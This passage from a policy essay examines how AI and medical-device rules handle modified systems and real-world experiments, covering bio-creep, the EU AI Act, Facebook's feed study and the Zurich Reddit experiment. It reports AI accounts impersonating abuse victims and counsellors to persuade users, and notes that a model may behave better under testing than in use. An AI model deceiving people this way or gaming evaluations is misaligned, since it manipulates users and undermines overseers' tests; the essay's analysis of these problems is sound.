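A plan can allow a long series of updates, and small losses can add up across them, as they can across many small changes to a nuclear plant. Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers try to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If the new treatment then becomes the standard for the next trial, treatments can get slightly worse each time.

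If each update may be worse than the last by up to a margin *d*, *n* updates can reduce performance by up to *n* × *d*. With a margin of 2 percentage points, ten updates could take the stroke software from 87 per cent sensitivity to 67, even though every update had passed its test. Unlike the allowance in the nuclear dose rule, a fixed margin does not shrink as the losses add up. The full loss is a worst case, because some updates will be improvements, and a version at the edge of the margin would usually fail a test that requires proof that the loss is within it. The company's plan avoids the problem because its criteria are fixed at 87 and 89 per cent, rather than set at "no more than 2 points worse than the current version".

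Feng and colleagues simulated this problem in response to an early FDA proposal for such plans. They counted an update as acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one of them rose. Two updates can each meet this rule and together make both measures worse. For example, if one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity, and the next does the reverse, both measures end up 1.25 points lower.

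They compared six policies for approving updates. The two most elaborate, BAC and BABR, test each new version against every version approved so far and limit the expected number of bad approvals over a given period. BAC has a fixed allowance for error. Each test uses part of the allowance, and that part becomes available again later. BABR also increases the allowance when a version proves better than its predecessors. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version, averaged over 50 runs of each simulation. Specificity followed a similar pattern, except that the original model in the last column had a specificity of 69 per cent.

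| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Same model retrained on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind: approve everything | not reported | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Reset: compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Baseline: compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
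| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% |

When the proposals slowly got worse, Reset lost about 7 points, while the policies with a longer memory lost about 1. But Reset did best when quality rose and fell. Baseline did badly there because the original model was poor, so even after the software had improved, Baseline approved much worse versions that still beat the original. Comparing each version with the original therefore prevents a slow decline below the starting level, but it does not protect later improvements.

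BAC and BABR performed well in all three simulations, but they were slow to approve updates. In the last simulation, average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5 per cent with either policy and 92.2 per cent with blind approval. All the policies that allowed updates ended with nearly the same performance, but patients would have spent longer with a worse version under the cautious ones.

The simulations mostly assumed that patients and data stayed the same over time. When the ranking of the models kept changing, BAC approved versions that looked good only briefly, and its average sensitivity was 68.7 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent when the model was never updated. Feng and colleagues concluded that BAC and BABR could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. As a possible remedy, they suggested that experts review the software thoroughly every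 couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

*AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024) also lists the cumulative effect of frequent small modifications among the risks identified. The study drew on conversations with only five practitioners, including a policy expert who had worked for the British device regulator, so it can show that practitioners recognise the problem but not how often devices get worse. In the United States, the required assessment of cumulative impact addresses this problem directly. The 2022 law also requires a manufacturer that claims equivalence to a device with a plan to compare its product with the version authorised before any changes under the plan. If the device has got worse under its plan, competitors therefore cannot use the worse version as their standard, at least until the FDA clears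 that version in a new submission.

### An FDA for frontier AI

Several people have proposed a similar regime for frontier AI. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged Congress to create an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what this would involve. It argues that the FDA has power over new medicines because it can both require tests and refuse approval. Companies run the tests the FDA wants because it can refuse the product, and the results give it grounds for its decision. Companies also have a reason to keep the FDA's trust, because they expect to submit more products.

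The combination works best if the regulator can identify the product, observe the tests and measure the main risks. A drug's molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, but an AI model's behaviour can change when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. It is unclear which of these changes would create a new product that needs approval. A change control plan might cover some of them, but it relies on a stated intended use, which a general-purpose model hardly has. A failed drug left on a shelf harms few people, but someone could steal an unreleased model, so a regulator might need to approve some training as well as deployment.

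The lack of well-defined experiments is probably a greater obstacle. Drug companies usually test a new drug on 20 to 80 people, then on up to several hundred, and then on as many as several thousand. Before each trial they define the dose, the patients and the outcome they will measure, and in the later phases the FDA also checks whether the design can produce valid evidence. The FDA then bases its decision on the drug on results from experiments whose plans it has already seen. Researchers also know many of the likely harms in advance. For example, they have studied liver damage from medicines for decades and can estimate how likely it is and what it leads to.

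AI evaluators had much more limited methods when Carpenter and Ezell were writing. In red teaming, a common method, people attack a model to find its flaws, but they tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Similarly, banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model, unlike a molecule, may also behave better during a test than in use.

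Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this makes approval impossible. The FDA developed its standards alongside medical research instead of waiting for perfect trials, and cancer researchers shaped its approach to testing drugs in phases. Some features of frontier AI could also help a regulator. For example, few companies can afford the largest models, and the enormous computing power those models need is hard to hide.

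Weak tests are a better argument against an FDA-style veto than against outside review. If nobody can yet measure a risk reliably, a regulator with a veto will have to decide largely on judgement, but so will the developer, which has more to gain from a release. An outside reviewer could still check whether the tests could find the harm in question. Approving a model on thin evidence and relying on later studies to fill the gaps would be riskier. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies.

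## Does an experiment require an intention to learn?

Under the nuclear rule, running a pump too fast for one night is an experiment whatever the engineers hope to gain from it. In American research ethics, purpose matters much more. The Common Rule, which many federal agencies apply to protect research participants, covers any "systematic investigation" "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", in the wording Marshall University gives its researchers. The current version dates from 2017, when the agencies revised the rule partly to deal better with behavioural and social science, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017).

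An activity that counts as research on people normally needs an ethics board's approval before it starts and informed consent from the participants. The Common Rule requires neither for an activity that does not count as research, however risky it is.

### Research and practice

Congress set up a national commission in 1974 and told it to consider, among other things, where accepted medical practice ends and research begins. It answered in the Belmont Report of 1979, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces in *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission defined practice as interventions that are meant only to improve a particular patient's well-being and have a reasonable chance of success, and research as testing a hypothesis in order to draw general conclusions.

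Suppose a surgeon invents an operation and performs it on 50 patients because she thinks it will help each of them. This is practice, because the commission held that a procedure is not research merely for being "new, untested or different". If she instead gives a randomly chosen half of the patients the old operation and compares the results, she is doing research. The whole activity then needs review, since any element of research is enough to require it.

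The commission recognized the danger of radically new procedures. It wanted doctors to study them formally at an early stage, and it expected medical practice committees to insist on this. Its members also leaned towards stronger oversight of medical practice in general but proposed no rules for it.

There is a good reason to distinguish treatment from research. A doctor who is only treating a patient should aim only at the patient's health, while a researcher may expose the patient to risk or inconvenience for the benefit of others, and the patient should have a say in that. But this reason concerns divided loyalties and doesn't depend on how well anybody understands the operation.

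The distinction between practice and research also fits companies badly. A company usually changes a product to make money, so the change is not practice in the commission's sense, and it is not research either unless the company sets out to learn something of general value.

### Changing a product with and without a comparison

A company whose chatbot has ten million users might want to make it more affectionate. It could give everyone the new version on Monday and never check how they react. Or it could give the new version to a random 1 per cent of users for a month, compare their loneliness with that of other users, and publish the results. Only the second plan looks like research, even though it exposes 100,000 people instead of ten million and might reveal harm in time to stop.

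Whether an ethics board would review the second plan depends on who pays and who takes part. The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, as the federal agency AmeriCorps explained when it adopted the rule in 2024. The rule mostly doesn't cover a private company spending its own money. The company may still face review if it takes a federal grant or works with a university. It may also face review if it is studying a drug, because drug law treats almost any use of a drug outside medical practice as an experiment. Ethics boards never see most comparisons of products. Large technology companies run tens of thousands of these comparisons a year, according to *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research*, and most users do not notice.

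Some people also argue that AI developers are not doing research when they collect data to train or check an algorithm, because the result is a working tool and not general knowledge. SACHRP, the federal government's advisory committee on research ethics, accepted this argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) only for an algorithm that nobody will use beyond the original data. The committee thought a tool intended for use on other people should face the same oversight as a new diagnostic test. But developers often use data that someone else collected for another purpose, and exemptions cover much of that work. The committee concluded that a lot of AI research follows the rules without adequately protecting the people in it.

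### Facebook's altered feeds

In January 2012 Facebook altered the News Feed, where users see their friends' posts, for 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock wanted to find out whether emotions spread between people who are not directly interacting, and reported the experiment in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Kramer worked at Facebook and the other two at Cornell University.

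For a week, software hid some friends' posts containing positive words from one group of users and some containing negative words from another. Each of these posts had a 10 to 90 per cent chance, depending on the user, of being left out of the feed at each viewing, but it stayed on the friend's page. Each group had a control group, whose feeds left out a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in more than 3 million posts that the users wrote themselves.

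People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per thousand words. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive words per thousand. The largest effect was a fiftieth of a standard deviation, far too small to detect with a few hundred participants. Word counts are an indirect measure of mood, so the study is better evidence about what people write than about how they feel.

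The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. After the study caused an outcry, Verma, the editor-in-chief of the journal that had published it, responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014). Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not prevent the researchers from using them. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Verma was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

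Facebook plainly intended to learn something, but it escaped review because it was a private company. The intention still explains much of the trouble that followed, because it led to a published paper. Facebook continually adjusts the algorithm that ranks posts in the feed. If it had permanently hidden some positive posts from everyone because this kept people on the site longer, a university ethics board would have had nothing to review and the public would probably never have heard of it.

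### AI persuasion on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. A university ethics committee had seen the researchers' plan beforehand.

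The draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how researchers randomly assigned each of 1,061 posts to one of three types of AI reply. Generic replies used only the post. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third type came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

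Personalised replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and the third type 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human comments. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error, so there is no good evidence that profiling people made the AI more persuasive. More than half of the posts had since disappeared from the forum, so the researchers discarded them. If users were more likely to delete discussions that had not changed their minds, the figures for AI are too high. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for all 1,783 AI comments, or about 8 per cent, so the result depends a good deal on which comments are included.

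Nobody had told the users or the moderators about the experiment, and the forum's rules prohibited AI comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that their instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

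The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university described non-binding advice. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers applied in April 2024 for a project of four studies, one of which used AI agents in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the board had approved arguments based on values and that the researchers then went further. If so, the study went beyond what the board had reviewed, much as Boeing's MCAS went beyond what its safety assessment had covered.

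The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The university's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* that researchers may do without consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. Afterwards, they must tell the participants and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, as one would ask a school before doing research there.

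The second condition is debatable here. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without involving any users. This is much less intrusive, but it cannot show whether an AI would change minds in a live discussion. Hurst also admitted that she might not have foreseen that the AI would pretend to be a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. An ethics board reviewing such a study would need to consider both consent and what the model is likely to write.

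### Do people object to experiments or to what is in them?

Both scandals could suggest that people dislike experiments as such, or merely that they dislike being deceived. To investigate this, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants in nine domains, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that the director put the reminders on posters, others read that they went on badges, and others read that the director tried both on the doctors of randomly chosen patients to see which worked better. People often approved of either policy for everyone but disapproved of the test.

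According to Nautilus, fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a policy applied to everyone mentioned consent, although the patients in that version had not consented to an untested policy either. The researchers suspected that people assume those in charge know what works, and are unsettled when a test shows that this is not so.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a more mundane explanation. If an experiment gives people a dessert containing either milk or peanuts, and 30 per cent of people cannot have milk while another 30 per cent cannot have peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30 per cent but the experiment is objectionable to 60 per cent, even if nobody dislikes experiments. They therefore compared the experiment with the policy each person liked less. In seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 on average and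 the less popular policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. The comparison was approximate because each participant in the original studies had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and his colleagues had to pair ratings from different people.

They also thought the remaining two scenarios were unfair to the experiment. Participants learned only from the description of the test that the hospital director had both posters and badges available and was withholding one of them from some patients for no stated reason. In their own six studies, reported in *Critical Condition*, people who accepted all the policies in a corporate experiment also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception and no consent.

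In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5. This design removes the dessert problem because it shows which policy each person liked less.

| Scenario | Average of the two policies | Each person's less-liked policy | Test | Share who objected only to the test |
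|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.99 | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% |
| Choice of drug at a walk-in clinic | 3.95 | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% |
| Employee retirement plans | 4.09 | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3.80 | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% |

In four of the five scenarios, people on average rated the test below the policy they liked less. Two of those four, on genetic testing and retirement plans, were scenarios the critics preferred, so the objection about posters and badges cannot explain the whole result. However, only about a quarter of participants objected to the test but to neither policy. The test was ranked worst of the three options by 44 per cent of participants and best by 37 per cent.

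In 2023 Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis repeated one of the original studies and found the same aversion. They then ran six variations, with changes such as using several hospitals instead of one doctor and asking six questions instead of one, and concluded that the effect was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that with so many changes at once, nobody could tell which ones mattered, and that some of the measures had shown the effect anyway. Some people do seem to dislike testing in itself, but how many seems to depend heavily on the wording. A regulator guided by public complaints would probably pay too much attention to careful comparisons and too little to untested policies applied to everyone.

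### Technology as a social experiment

Some philosophers think that an experiment needs no experimenter with a wish to learn. Van de Poel, who calls a technology experimental when people have little experience of operating it, argues that introducing one is a social experiment even if nobody planned it that way. Tests in a laboratory cannot reveal every effect, so society discovers the rest after the introduction. He does not conclude that such introductions are wrong. He proposes conditions for judging them, based on four principles of medical ethics:

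- To avoid harm, those responsible should have no other reasonable way of gaining the knowledge. They should contain and monitor the risks, expand gradually, and be able and willing to stop.
- To do good, they should have reason to expect benefits for society, and it should be clear who is responsible for what.
- To respect autonomy, they should inform the people affected, let them influence the experiment and allow them to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it.
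- To be just, they should protect vulnerable people, share hazards and benefits fairly, and reverse any harm or compensate for it.

An AI developer would meet several of these conditions if it first released a model to a few thousand users, watched for harm and could switch the model off. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot stop the experiment.

Linnet Taylor applies a similar idea to AI in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Software companies now release products that they never stop testing, and they observe users in real time. Taylor regards generative AI as an extreme case because nobody has a formal duty to consider potential harm beforehand. She wants regulators to update the definition of experimentation to include digital testing, which its subjects often cannot see.

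Her argument is most convincing where an organisation really is testing something on people with little choice, as in the trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps. She also mentions lawyers who filed AI-drafted briefs with invented citations. They used a faulty tool and did not check its output, and both problems can be handled legally without classing the tool's use as an experiment.

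Ethics boards might not help much with harm on this scale anyway. Mary Gray notes in *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust* (2024) that the Belmont principles concern individual participants, whereas an AI model can harm a whole group, most of whose members were never participants. The Common Rule also bars boards from considering the long-range effects of new knowledge, and according to SACHRP, most boards would read this as preventing them from weighing harm to groups.

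### What the wider meaning costs

If introducing anything with uncertain effects is an experiment, then so is introducing a new bus timetable. Nobody could review every such case, and the term would no longer help a regulator choose which ones to review. Van de Poel's definition excludes the timetable, but it is still hard to say exactly what counts as an experiment. Calling a product release an experiment can also give it too much credit, because people expect to learn something from an experiment, and a company that doesn't monitor its product's effects may learn almost nothing.

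Consent raises a harder problem. A medical trial can go on without a patient who refuses to join, but if every member of society could refuse a new technology, a single refusal would stop it. Asking only the users would leave out other people who could be harmed, such as the victims of a fraudster who uses an AI model. Van de Poel therefore relies on democratic approval instead of individual consent. A majority could then impose a risk on a minority, which his fairness conditions are meant to limit. Nuclear licensing already works roughly like this, since a plant's neighbours can seek a hearing on a licence amendment but cannot veto it.

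The third drawback is that review can discourage measurement. In a talk, Meyer (2019) argued that health systems, schools, businesses and governments often have an ethical obligation to experiment, because otherwise they would not know the effects of their policies. If only comparisons need approval, the easiest way to avoid applying for it is not to make comparisons. A company could then release an update like the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, to all its users with less paperwork than it would need to test the update on 1 per cent of them.

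The nuclear definition does not create this incentive, because it applies whether or not anyone collects data. For AI, it would make sense to ask two separate questions. The first is whether a developer is exposing people to something outside what it has tested, which calls for a safety review. The second is whether it is using them to gain knowledge for others, which calls for their consent or a good substitute. Facebook's experiment raised mainly the second issue, and the Zurich study raised both. A company that gives ten million people an untested chatbot and never looks at the results raises only the first, and the Common Rule would not require it to submit anything for review.

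## How do AI laws treat a modified model or a trial in real conditions?

The EU AI Act has separate rules for changing an AI system and for testing one on people. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must assess a "high-risk" system before release and again after certain changes. To test the system on people before release, the provider generally needs an authority's approval and the participants' consent. California and New York require developers to publish information about new or heavily modified models, but don't require them to ask for permission.

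High-risk systems include those used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. In a conformity assessment, the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

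### When a change makes a new system

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification. A change qualifies if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It happens after the provider has put the system on the market or into service.
- It was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment".
- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

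The planning condition serves the same purpose as the FDA's predetermined change control plans but is looser. The provider describes the planned changes in its own assessment, and the definition sets no standard for how precise the description must be. "We will retrain the model on new data" might be enough on a generous reading. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is stricter and exempts only changes that the provider has both determined in advance and assessed.

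The AI Act's definition covers changes that affect compliance, without specifying that the effect must be harmful, so it could include a change that makes a system more accurate. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) compares the Act with the EU's rules on machinery, which cover an unplanned change only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The Act's article requires that compliance "is affected", but the recital refers to a change that "may affect" it. American nuclear licensees spent years arguing with their regulator over the word "may". A recital does not bind as an article does, so the narrower wording should prevail, but a cautious provider may follow the wider one.

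A substantially modified system counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. Usually no regulator is involved, unlike when a nuclear licensee has to apply for an amendment. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and only biometric systems may need an outside body. The definition of substantial modification therefore works mostly like a rule for when a nuclear operator has to repeat its own safety analysis.

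### Retraining, a new prompt and an agent that learns

Ferrario gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease outbreak changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds a new kind of explanation for each decision and constraints to reduce differences between age groups. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays the same, but many doctors think they are now using a different system.

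Under the Act, the change could be a substantial modification even though accuracy stayed stable, because accuracy is only one of the requirements. The explanations also matter for transparency, and in the example they have become useless to doctors talking to patients' families. If the provider did not plan these changes, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it planned the retraining but not the new explanations, the new explanations could still count as a substantial modification. The hospital might also have become a provider, since the Act gives a provider's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system.

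The provider in the example has sold licences to twelve institutions. If one hospital's copy has drifted, somebody must decide whether the evidence about it applies to the other eleven. Ferrario finds no test in the Act for whether two copies of a stand-alone system count as the same.

There is also no numerical threshold comparable to the nuclear rule's tenth of the remaining margin. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0 per cent of cases before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and in 10.8 per cent afterwards. It presents the drop as evidence for deciding whether the update is a substantial modification, but leaves the decision to lawyers. The figures alone are not enough to decide this, because the drop might be an improvement if the original model sent too many healthy people to hospital.

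A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before users write to it. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and it changes the prompt from "rank by relevant experience" to "prefer applicants who are likely to stay for five years". The company has not retrained the model, but the Act refers to a change to an AI system, not to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets). The new instruction could put older applicants or women at a disadvantage, which would affect compliance with the requirements on risk and data. If the provider did not plan for the change, it could therefore be a substantial modification. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would almost certainly not be one.

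Agents are harder to classify. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools such as email or a database. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, distinguish three ways in which one can change during use:

- **Expected adaptation.** The agent picks tools from a documented list, or looks up information during a conversation. If the provider tested and documented this, it is not a substantial modification.
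- **Continued learning.** The agent updates its weights using data from its users. Unless the provider planned and tested this, the result may be a substantial modification.
- **Emergent drift.** The agent finds new ways to combine its tools, or builds up a memory that gradually changes what it does. Nobody decided to make a change, and there may be no moment at which one happened.

Older EU product guidance does not help much with drift. The Commission's Blue Guide treats a product as new if an update changes its functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, the update also changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then makes the modified product available. This test suits a software update with a date and a version number, but an agent's changes through memory have neither, and the same copy stays in service throughout.

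*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) finds this kind of drift in 56 of 695 incidents, and traces it in 43 of the 56 to what the agent had kept from earlier exchanges. These incidents cannot show how common drift is among agents that cause no trouble, but they suggest that memory deserves as much attention as retraining.

Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it when the difference passes a set limit. They argue that a provider that cannot trace an agent's drift cannot lawfully sell it for high-risk uses, because it cannot show that the agent still complies. This reading of the law is demanding, but it follows from the duties to log and monitor. Like the pre-1999 nuclear rule, it places the burden of uncertainty on the operator.

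*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) takes a different approach for agents that assess borrowers. The model stays fixed, and the agent may improve only its harness, the software around the model. The provider lists the permitted edits in advance, along with the test each new version must pass. The paper argues that such changes fall under Article 43(4), under which planned changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications. However, the plan depends on what the test can detect. The benchmark data did not record characteristics such as sex or ethnicity, so nobody could have noticed if a new version treated one group of borrowers worse.

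Official guidelines on substantial modification may settle some of these cases, but the Commission's AI Office was still developing them in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE. Smaller changes will still be a problem for users. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) points out that a doctor learns over months when to trust a system, and a permitted update can make that experience misleading. The paper proposes telling each group of users about a change once it passes a threshold that matters for their work, since users would soon stop reading notices if they got one for every update.

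### Trials before release

Article 60 of the Act allows a provider to test a high-risk system on real people outside a regulatory sandbox (a supervised environment for testing new products) before finishing the conformity assessment. The Act defines such a trial as temporary and aimed at gathering reliable data, so, unlike under the nuclear rule, the intent to learn helps determine what counts as a trial.

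The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in the country where the trial will take place. The authority must approve both the plan and the trial. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat both as approved, unless national law rules this out. The provider must also register the trial. Mishcon de Reya's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, lists a unique identification number and the provider's contact details among the required entries.

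A trial may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the trial, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. For example, if a system rejects a job applicant during a trial, a person must be able to put the applicant back on the list.

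Participants must give free and informed consent before taking part. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the rule that they must receive clear information about the nature and aims of the trial and any inconvenience it may cause. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being penalized, and can ask for their personal data to be permanently deleted. The police may test a system without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but the test and its outcome must not harm the people concerned.

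These conditions resemble those for medical research, and the researchers who ran AI accounts in a Reddit forum would not have met several of them. But Article 60 would not have applied to that study, because winning arguments online is not a high-risk use. For the same reason, it would generally not apply to a company that tests a more affectionate chatbot on 100,000 users.

Article 60 also covers only tests done before a system goes on the market. A provider does not need approval under Article 60 to try a small or planned change on some users of a system already on sale. A substantially modified system counts as new, so a provider would need approval to test it on users before its new assessment.

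An authority must approve a trial of an AI system on 200 job applicants, but the provider can usually assess the finished product itself and sell it to employers with two million applicants. The rule is stricter for trials because nobody has yet shown that the system being tested meets the requirements. But this gives a provider that is confident in its laboratory results a reason to skip the trial.

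### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It was published in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

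| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Trials in real conditions, as extended | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems with a listed use, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The amendment extended Article 60 to products such as medical devices and lifts. The extension has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The rules for trials therefore already apply, but the conformity assessment that normally follows a trial does not become compulsory until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a provider can release a new hiring system without the assessment, so it has little reason to apply for a trial.

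For aircraft, machinery and some other products with their own safety laws, a new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow trials. A country that allows them must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The framework must include most of the conditions in Article 60, but not the requirement that the system's decisions be reversible. This omission is probably deliberate, because a machine's physical actions, such as striking someone, can't be undone.

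Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before that date may go on selling others as long as the design stays the same. A significant change triggers all the duties at once, including the conformity assessment. An older system may never have had one, so its provider would have no list of planned changes to rely on. Some providers will probably put off improvements to stay exempt, as nuclear licensees dropped beneficial changes that would have needed an amendment.

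### A third of the original compute

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no single intended purpose, so the half of the Article 3(23) definition that refers to intended purpose would make little sense for them. The Act places duties on the provider of the model instead. When another company modifies the model, someone must decide whether that company also becomes a provider.

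Under the Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm that the most capable models pose. The Commission's indication of a significant change is that the modification used more than one third of the compute (the number of calculations spent on training) that went into the original model.

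If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, a company could use up to 10²⁵ to modify it without reaching the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, and the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. A company that reaches it has duties only for its modification, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the figure for a model with systemic risk, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ calculations instead. This can make the threshold oddly low. If a model was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, a company that knew the figure could use about 1.7 × 10²⁶ to modify it before reaching the threshold, while one that did not would reach it at about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a fiftieth as many.

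The guideline does not apply to the original developer. The Commission considers a model to be the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main training run, so OpenAI or Google cannot create a legally new model by fine-tuning an old one, and their duties continue.

Compute has advantages as a threshold. A company can calculate it before training starts, an outsider can check it against records, and a very large training run is more likely than a small one to give a model new abilities. A regulator could reasonably start with compute to find the few companies building something close to a new model.

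The compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how uncertain the outcome is, though. The model that stopped recommending urgent care did so after fine-tuning, which normally uses far less than a third of the original compute. New tools can let a model that only answered questions move money, with no further training. Conversely, a developer might use a lot of compute to train a model further on familiar data and get roughly what it expected.

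The threshold also doesn't count compute added by earlier modifications. If three companies modify a model in turn, each using 30 per cent of the original compute, they will nearly double the total compute, though none of them will have reached a third. Few chains of companies could afford this today, and a single cheap modification that removes a safeguard is a more realistic worry.

The Commission's guideline covers only who should carry a model provider's duties. It would be absurd to make a small firm document a frontier model's training because it had fine-tuned the model on its own customer emails. But a modification below the threshold still needs some test of safety, and the amount of compute used is little help in judging that.

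### When a developer must update its report

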